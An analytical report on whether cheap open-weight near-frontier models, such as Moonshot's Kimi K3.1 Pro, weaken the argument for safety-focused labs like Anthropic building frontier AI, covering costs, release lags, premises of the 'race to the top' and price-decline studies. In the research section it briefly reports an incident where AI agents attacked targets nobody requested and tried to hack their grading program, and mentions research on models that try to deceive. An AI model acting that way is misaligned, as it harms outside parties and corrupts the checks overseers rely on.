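# Does cheap near-frontier AI weaken the case for safety-focused labs leading the field?

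## Frontier models, cheap followers and the terms of the question

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, and some say they do so partly for safety. They argue that a lab worried about the dangers of AI must work at or near the frontier to study the real risks, set practices that rivals copy and influence governments. This report calls that plan the frontier-leadership strategy. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has explained it most fully and calls the part about rivals copying the "race to the top".

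The strategy assumes that a lead is worth having, but leads have become short. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before, on a broad index of tests. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. If a model at a fifth of the price matches the leading one within about two months, what has a safety-focused lab gained by leading?

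The leading lab keeps improving its models while others catch up. Five days after Moonshot published its model, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, priced 20% below its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The new model scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leading lab therefore always has some advantage over its followers, but it keeps each one for only a few months. The dispute is over whether a lab can do enough for safety in those months to justify advancing the frontier to gain that lead.

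### What it costs to train, run and buy a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets. In the first phase, pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. In post-training, the model attempts tasks such as writing working code, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

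Both phases consume compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of tokens in the training text. A bigger model trained on more text costs more on both counts at once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so by the rule that is a text of very roughly 18 trillion tokens. For o1, the OpenAI model that R1 set out to match, Epoch AI's guess is ten times as many operations.

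Epoch AI found that labs use most of their compute for experiments, such as testing whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale, rather than for final training runs. Salaries add to the cost too, with junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. The reported cost of one training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reaching the frontier, and Epoch AI considers many of the claims about how little R1 cost to be overstated.

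Running a model is a separate expense that recurs with every use. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token it uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", blocks of parameters that it can switch in and out. This reduces the computation, but the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators working together. Although the model is free to download, using it at full strength takes a company's budget, or at least enough money to rent a share of the hardware.

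The price customers pay is a third quantity. Developers sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers, and charge by the token. The price has to cover the running cost and, if the company is ever to make money, the research and training as well. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much of each it covers. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot released the model's weights in July. Most of them charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot, though only Moonshot had paid to train it.

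A lower price per token also does not guarantee a cheaper result, because models differ in how many tokens they use for a task. Willison's standard test for a new model is to have it draw a pelican riding a bicycle. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that the price of the drawing at the highest effort setting rose from 63 cents with the older model to 89 cents with the newer one. One setting lower, it fell from 34 cents to 18. To make fair comparisons, analysts track the price of a fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test. That price falls several-fold a year.

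### Open weights, distillation, efficiency and lag

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Claude and GPT are closed, so customers can reach them only through services that the developer controls or licenses. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the stricter label "open source" for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the standard definition requires. For safety, the most important difference is that publishing a model is irreversible. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, tighten its safeguards or withdraw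 it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, leaving aside improvements in the chips. Moonshot says changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its previous generation, K2. The company could have matched K2 with roughly two-fifths of the compute, but it chose to build a much larger model.

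The lag is the time between the first model to reach some level of capability and the first follower to match it. Raschka measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. The result depends on the dates chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but only 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot first sold access to it. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model first scored as high. The lag also depends on the test. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

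All these figures describe the public frontier, the best models anyone has released. Labs also hold back models, sometimes for months, and outsiders cannot measure how much further ahead this internal frontier is. Raschka gives the same caution about his numbers.

### The companies

At the start of December 2026, three American companies had the leading publicly available models. Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2. Its safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, but vetted organisations can apply for a sister version, Claude Mythos 5.2, that answers more of them. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November at the same price as Fable 5.2, $8 and $40. Google had Gemini 4 Carbon, which it introduced in late October as its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*).

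The best-known followers are Chinese: Moonshot AI (Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM models), and Alibaba (Qwen models). All four have published model weights. They are fast followers, developers that reach frontier capabilities some months after the leaders, usually with less compute. Their best models are near-frontier models, which match the public frontier as it stood up to about a year earlier.

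Frontier developers also sell cheap models. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, the same as the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work". Open weights also come from outside China; Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December.

### Four releases

- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 had done a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis from that month under which R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.
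- **April 2026.** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from general release, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave it to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations to secure their software. A model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, went on general release with safeguards on 9 June, as told in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
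- **July 2026.** Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The company's own announcement conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.
- **October 2026.** Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. It is K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release.

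### Three gaps

When people discuss "the lead" in AI, they conflate three gaps: between leading labs, between closed and open-weight models, and between the United States and China.

The gap between the leading labs is small and depends on the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's new model beats GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on nearly every test for which they have scores, but that Gemini leads on one set of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. About a week after the model's launch, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer model, which made part of the comparison out of date.

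Closed models lead open-weight ones more clearly. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of model capability and open models held the next four. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January.

The gap between closed and open models differs from the American lead over China, even though most of the strong open models are Chinese. China is ahead among open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, only matched a level that a closed model had reached about six months earlier, which puts it some three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. The gap between closed and open models also depends on what companies decide to publish. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, and Meta, once the loudest American advocate of open models,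 was reportedly backing away from them. Baidu had moved towards open releases after R1. If the best Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights, open models would fall further behind closed ones without China falling further behind the United States.

Cheap diffusion, the spread of capabilities to developers with less money and compute, mainly affects the gap between closed and open models and the gap between the two countries. A new method changes the distance between two developers only if it helps one of them more. Epoch AI points out that if both sides gain equally, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all rich in compute and read the same papers, so a general gain in efficiency does little to change their order. Distillation helps developers that are behind more than it helps the leader, because they can learn from a stronger model and the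 leader has none to learn from except its own.

Kimi's 64-day lag is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic gains from being ahead of OpenAI, or level with it. If leading is valuable because of what the other American labs copy, a fast follower in Beijing could leave most of that value intact, at least until it starts to take the leaders' customers. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability with careful developers for a while, the lag is close to a direct measurement of how long they can do so, for any capability that the index captures and that Moonshot has not deliberately trained out.

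## The argument for safety-focused labs at the frontier, premise by premise

How much a short lead matters depends on what the lab wants it for, and labs have given different reasons over the years. OpenAI gave an early one in its 2018 Charter, which set out principles for its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. But it also feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even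 chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic based the case mainly on research. It believed that safety researchers had to study frontier systems, which takes an organisation that can work with large models and also puts safety first. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. By January 2026 the case also included commercial success, which the document says pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since explained the race to the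 top at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes how it works and its drawbacks.

Put together, these texts come to something like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not safety-focused labs take part.
2. Some important safety research needs frontier models.
3. Rivals copy the safety practices of a leading lab.
4. Building frontier models gives a lab a voice in policy.
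5. A lead gives a lab time to be careful.
6. Sales of frontier models can pay for all this.
7. These gains outweigh the harm of speeding up the field.

Therefore a safety-focused lab should build models at or near the frontier.

Premises 2 to 6 each describe a separate benefit, so the argument could still hold if one or two of them were false. It fails without premise 7, which is hard to believe unless premise 1 is true. The benefits also require different positions in the field. Some may require a lab to have the best model, others only to be within a few months of the best (near-parity), and others only to take part by training large models about a year behind the leaders'. Cheap near-frontier models could therefore defeat the case for being first without weakening the case for taking part.

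### Two similar arguments

Amodei writes that the race to the top is not a plan to hurry so that safe AI arrives before somebody else's unsafe AI. Under such a plan, a lab that came second would have failed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces a message from the time of OpenAI's founding that argues for finishing first. The message's writer thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to "do it first". In a race to the top, by contrast, a lab does good by example, even from second place, so it needs rivals who stay in business and can afford to imitate it.

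OpenAI's promise to stand aside belongs with the first-to-finish plan, since it depends on who is about to build AGI. It also suits a field with few entrants. If OpenAI stopped work tomorrow to help a safer rival, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on, and the race that OpenAI wanted to prevent would continue with one fewer competitor. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects instead that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That would cover more of the field, but Altman does not say what would trigger it.

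The argument also has a national version, which is easy to confuse with a single lab's strategy because Anthropic promotes both. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chip exports and disrupted distillation by Chinese developers. Anthropic's main reason is political. It expects the governments under which the most capable systems appear to shape the rules for using them, and it wants those governments to be democratic. It also has a safety reason. If American and Chinese labs were close in capability, they would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

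The national argument doesn't require Anthropic to be first, because a country leads if any of its labs leads. Amodei wants rivals to match Anthropic's practices, but the company's national policy is to stop Chinese developers from matching its models. The national argument also needs a far longer lead than the race to the top does. When Anthropic published the paper in May, it put the American lead at several months or more, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. Cheap near-frontier models therefore threaten the national argument more directly than they threaten the race to the top. Anthropic partly concedes this when it warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting cheap near-frontier ones to use faster, at home and abroad.

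### Would someone build it anyway?

The first premise is about everyone except the lab that relies on it, so it doesn't require the lab to hold any particular position. Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, denies the premise in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that nothing about the AI future is inevitable. He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction the money is, and that regulation can change that direction by changing where the money is.

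He is right that "coming regardless" takes present policy for granted. But while a government could perhaps stop everyone, a lab can only stop itself, so it needs only the weaker premise that others would go on building without it. That is hard to doubt when OpenAI, Google and at least four Chinese developers are working on models close to the best. Cheap near-frontier AI makes this premise more secure, because the more developers can reach a given level, the less difference it makes if one abstains.

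Cheap near-frontier models also expose an ambiguity in the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway, which could mean that it would arrive eventually without safety-focused labs or that it would arrive just as soon. In its paper on China, Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talented staff, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models, and maintains that Chinese labs lack the domestic compute to compete. If so, some of this AI is arriving as quickly as it is because developers can copy the leaders. Anthropic can still say that OpenAI and Google would have reached the same point without it, but it can't easily say this about developers that, by its own account, depend on models like Claude to keep up.

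### Which safety research needs the newest model?

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI's feedback based on written principles, and Debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Researchers also need to know how methods and problems change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to gather convincing evidence of it.

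All four reasons are about large or capable models, which in 2023 meant almost only the models of a few leading labs. That is no longer true, and Amodei's own account of what has changed shows why. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so there was little to study. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

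He published that in September 2026, when the best model Anthropic sold was Claude Fable 5.1. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched it on Raschka's index. If Fable 5.1 was a gold mine in September, Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably one in November. This is an inference, since models with equal scores on capability tests can have different failings, but a lab that says dangers come with capability should find it plausible. The case is even easier to make for Constitutional AI and Debate, since they already worked on the large models of 2023.

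For researchers outside the labs, an open-weight model can be a better subject than a closed one. They can study which internal computations produce a behaviour (mechanistic interpretability), or retrain the model to have a particular flaw and test whether their methods detect it. Customers who use Claude through an API can do neither unless Anthropic lets them.

Researchers can study some of the most worrying failures without the strongest model. In an online discussion of Anthropic's essay in March 2023, an Anthropic employee said that much of the company's work on dangerous failures used "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately produce a failure. The employee said these models were much less capable than the people or systems overseeing them. One idea behind such work is that models may try to deceive before they are good at it, so researchers could catch the first attempts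 in small models or early in training.

The newest model is still needed mostly for studying things that have never happened before. Evidence about them comes first from whoever has the strongest systems. Anthropic reports that with access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Nobody could have found that out in April from an open-weight model. Amodei gives a more worrying example, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

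Research on how behaviour develops during training is also difficult outside the lab that built the model. The developer has every intermediate version and knows what went into the training data, whereas people who download a model normally get only the finished version. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that knew how to get new safety research into real systems quickly, and a lab needs its own systems to do that.

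None of this requires a lab to be in first place, though. Amodei learned from the swarm even though it was OpenAI's. Researchers studying new dangers need access to the strongest models, but a lab can give that access to outsiders, as Amodei proposes that all frontier companies do with embedded evaluators. For most other work, a model nearly as strong is enough. A two-month head start also matters less if the study takes six months.

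The premise still holds, but it supports the argument less strongly than it did. In 2023 a lab that stayed out of frontier development risked having nothing worthwhile to study. Now it could study large open-weight models, though it would see each new capability later than frontier labs do and would have to rent the hardware, which a company can afford but many university groups cannot.

One participant in the 2023 discussion drew a more radical conclusion from Anthropic's expectation that large models would suddenly develop surprising abilities. The participant argued that this was a reason to stop scaling and work out exactly what had changed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 before building anything bigger. In Amodei's analogy, that would have meant more experiments on bacteria. The proposal is stronger now that existing models offer so much to study, and Amodei has moved partway towards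 it by asking for a slower pace.

### Influence on rivals and governments

Amodei describes several ways in which one lab's good conduct can spread. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that a lab publishes. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders supervise the industry. His most vivid example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same kind of pressure.

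He acknowledges that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull the others up "with more force", being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully, contrary to what he calls a common assumption.

That footnote matters a good deal, because it makes first place a matter of degree. Publishing a technique requires no rank at all. Recruitment requires a lab to attract people whom its rivals also want, which a company a year behind would struggle to do but a close second could manage. Amodei's favourite example points the same way. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he recalled that Anthropic had been the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter security and safeguards to more dangerous capabilities,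 and that the other companies followed within months. Anthropic published that policy in September 2023, when its best model, Claude 2, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. If the others did copy Anthropic, they copied a company that was behind. (Whether such policies changed what anyone did is a matter for the evidence on how practices spread.)

All this works best among the American labs, which compete for the same staff and customers. A candidate who turns down OpenAI for Anthropic probably has little effect on the Chinese lab Moonshot.

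The labs offer less evidence that being at the frontier gives them a voice in policy. OpenAI asserted in its Charter that advocacy alone would not be enough, and Askell and colleagues assert that commercial success increases Anthropic's influence. Amodei can at least point to a sequence of events. In September Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, and a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This sequence suggests that Anthropic may have influenced the accord, but it does not show that the commitment caused the recommendation or that a smaller company would have been ignored.

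Leading the field also makes a lab's calls for caution less credible. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is winning. A lab close to the front would face less of this suspicion and could still describe the technology from experience, so being near the front may serve this premise about as well as leading does. Followers could also weaken the premise by adding to the fear of falling behind that Anthropic itself predicts, which would give ministers a reason to ignore anyone who recommends caution.

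### Time and money

The fifth premise depends most on a lab being ahead. A lab has time to delay a release only if no less careful developer will catch up in the meantime, so the lead that matters is the one over the closest such developer. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, and Anthropic considers OpenAI less careful, then Anthropic has no time to delay, however far behind Moonshot is.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No lab has a lead that long. If a lab two months ahead held its capabilities still for a year while everyone else kept up the old pace, it would end the year ten months behind. The real gap might be smaller, because followers who learn from the leader's outputs would slow down too, but other leading labs would not. Amodei seems to accept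 this. He proposes that developers slow down together so that none of them loses its place, which is a different plan from building a lead and then using it.

Anthropic has put caution ahead of commercial advantage at least once. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic arguably could have had the "ChatGPT moment" itself, and that waiting had real commercial consequences. The delay gave Anthropic some months with a strong model and, by Amodei's account, set the company's culture, but it did not hold the field back for long. This is a fair illustration of how long one careful lab can delay the field when another is close behind.

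A lab cannot simply build a frontier model and keep it unreleased, as Anthropic did in 2022, because it needs sales to fund the next one. The sixth premise therefore requires customers who will pay more for the lab's models than for cheaper ones. A lab whose models are only about as capable as the cheaper ones might still win those customers if its product has other merits. Followers that charge a fifth of the price clearly threaten this premise, but whether they actually take the leaders' income is an empirical question. The premise also changes the strategy, because a lab that depends on sales has to keep releasing competitive models, even when its research would benefit from a pause.

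### Is it worth speeding up the field?

Anthropic acknowledged the downside from the beginning. *Core views* describes a balancing act in which the company must try to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, without being so cautious that the most safety-conscious researchers are left with systems far behind the frontier.

The balance depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which Anthropic said it did not know. It described a range from optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are largely sufficient, to pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control systems much more capable than people. In that case, Anthropic's job would be to prove the danger and raise the alarm. In the discussion of the essay, the member of Anthropic's staff said that views in the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the possibilities, and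 called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". A critic objected that the same actions cannot suit every scenario, because fast scaling is tolerable if safety turns out to be easy and reckless if it is nearly impossible. A lab that scales fast is therefore, in practice, betting that safety will be on the easier side.

The harm is also difficult to measure because it depends on other people's decisions. A lab can speed up the field by publishing a method or showing customers what is possible, and even an unreleased model may do so if others hear about it. One participant in the same discussion guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The guess isn't evidence that this happened, but it illustrates why holding back a release may not be enough to prevent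 the harm.

In discussing China, Anthropic argues that close competition leads firms to release models sooner and with less care. This makes the seventh premise harder to defend, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now in that sort of competition. A safety-focused lab that joins the leaders sets them an example, but it also adds to the competitive pressure on them.

Developers that can cheaply follow the frontier reduce the difference that any one lab's abstention would make, which favours taking part. But within months they also turn a frontier advance into models that they sell cheaply or give away, and the leader has no control over the safeguards on those models. Any harm the models do counts against leading, at least to the extent that the followers could not have built them as soon on their own. This counts most heavily against being first, since a lab that only matches what others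 have already released gives followers little that they could not get elsewhere.

### What Anthropic's early supporters expected

Some people thought Anthropic had promised to keep to near-parity with the frontier. They say the company let supporters believe it would not push the frontier and then pushed it. Their complaint does not depend on what models cost.

One participant in the 2023 discussion recalled an Anthropic employee recently telling them that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. At least one early investor who talked to Amodei had the impression that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Someone else who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 remembered a more detailed plan, in which Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research, release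 only second-best ones, and wait for a competitor to move before catching up. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with such a plan, but in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

Anthropic denies that it broke a promise. When a critic asked, it said that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond it. Employees have said that restraint was at most a priority for a time and never an explicit commitment. One recalled that, before joining, they had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release, and said the scaling policy had since replaced this looser approach. Under the policy, Anthropic judged a model by the harm it could do and not by whether competitors had something similar, so a rival's release of a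 dangerous model would not justify Anthropic releasing one.

The critics' case rests largely on private conversations, and people can mistake statements of intention for commitments. But the people who recall these conversations had different relationships to the company, and their accounts largely agree. The case also has some support in print. Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. Although this did not promise that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, a reader in 2023 could easily have thought the company intended to.

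The appeal to the scaling policy is now somewhat weaker. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company later gave up its pledge to pause because it saw little point while everyone else was "blazing ahead". This reasoning relies on the first premise, that others will build powerful AI anyway. If that is a reason to take part, it is an equally good reason not to stop, and it can be invoked whenever stopping might be called for.

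Amodei replies more generally that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy. That may be true, but the fifth premise requires outsiders to trust that a lab will use its lead for caution when the time comes. Assurances that the company and its early supporters remember so differently are a poor basis for that trust.

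## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Several premises of the argument for leading depend on how long a new capability stays expensive. A lab can charge a premium for it only until someone sells the same thing for less. To measure how soon that happens, analysts record the price of a fixed capability at successive dates and fit an exponential curve to it. If the price starts at P₀ and falls r-fold a year, then after t years it is

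P(t) = P₀ / rᵗ

Epoch AI published the best-known estimates of this kind in 2025. One of its curves tracks the price of the cheapest model that does at least as well as the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The price per million tokens was $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023, $15 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, $0.50 for Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, $0.13 for Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 and $0.12 for Phi 4 in December 2024. The fitted curve falls 40-fold a year.

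The actual prices fell much less smoothly than that. They dropped 115-fold in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months. Calculated from only the first and last prices, the decline is about 27-fold a year. The curve is based on six models. The score is also a low bar, since GPT-4 got 33% on questions with four possible answers, where guessing gets 25%.

### The Price of Progress

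Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) at MIT made a more careful attempt in *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They priced whole tests instead of tokens, multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time. The token counts and scores came from Epoch AI. They took the lowest price on offer for each model from copies of the Artificial Analysis website that the Internet Archive had saved between April 2024 and November 2025.

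They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The GPQA sample had 138 prices for 93 models. The SWE-bench sample had only 21 prices for 19 models. For each test they then estimated

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

where t is time in years. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient that matters is β₂, the yearly change in the log of the price at a constant score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

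The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer who cared only about score and price would never choose it.

| Test | Prices in the sample | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
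| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5 to 10-fold fall in price each year. The SWE-bench figure adds little support because its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. This uncertainty matters because repairing software is much closer to what customers pay for than answering exam questions.

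Prices also fall more slowly when all models are included, not just the good bargains: 3.8-fold a year on GPQA, 7-fold on the mathematics problems and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers of the other models were aiming for something other than a low price, such as speed. The headline rate applies to a customer who switches whenever a better deal appears, so a company that has built its software around one model may not see prices fall nearly as fast.

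Prices also fell at very different rates depending on capability. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that distillation and designs that use only part of a model at a time may have cut costs more for capable models. The top band is the most relevant to a frontier lab, but its estimate may be fragile. In an online discussion of an earlier version of the analysis, they mentioned that the highest band had only two data points.

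### Algorithms, chips and competition

A price can fall because a model takes less computation to run, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these causes. Anyone with the hardware can serve an open-weight model, so its lowest price should be close to what it costs to run. The price of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining fall, roughly 3-fold a year, to what they call algorithmic progress.

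They attribute most of the difference between how fast prices fall for open-weight models and for the market as a whole to competition. Based on the table, that difference is only about 1.2-fold a year on GPQA, but 2.5-fold on the mathematics problems. In one middle band of GPQA scores, the overall price dropped so abruptly that no exponential fits it well, while open-weight prices did not drop this way. They attribute this to competition too.

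Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Using this newer figure still leaves the estimate for algorithms at about 3-fold. The assumption that the lowest price equals the running cost is weaker. A reader of the earlier version questioned it, and the researchers agreed that many providers probably consider speed as well as cost when they set prices.

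The split gives some idea of how long prices can keep falling, because sellers can cut their margins only to zero, while technical improvement has no such obvious limit. But "algorithmic progress" here includes better training data and distillation, and distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Some of the 3-fold improvement therefore probably depends on somebody continuing to advance the frontier.

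### Why Epoch AI's estimates were higher

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six tests. One of three reasons Gundlach and colleagues give for the gap is that Epoch AI used the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer reasoning models generate before they answer.

Epoch AI also covered an earlier period, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, which included the first rush of competition after GPT-4. It had far fewer models, with only four to six prices on each GPQA curve, so one unusually cheap release could change the slope considerably. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

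Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) calls its earlier work less than ideal as evidence because it left out reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to developers training for the tests. The new estimate, which it describes as very rough, is a 5 to 10-fold fall a year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell about 3-fold in those eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, so a per-token series would have shown a price rise.

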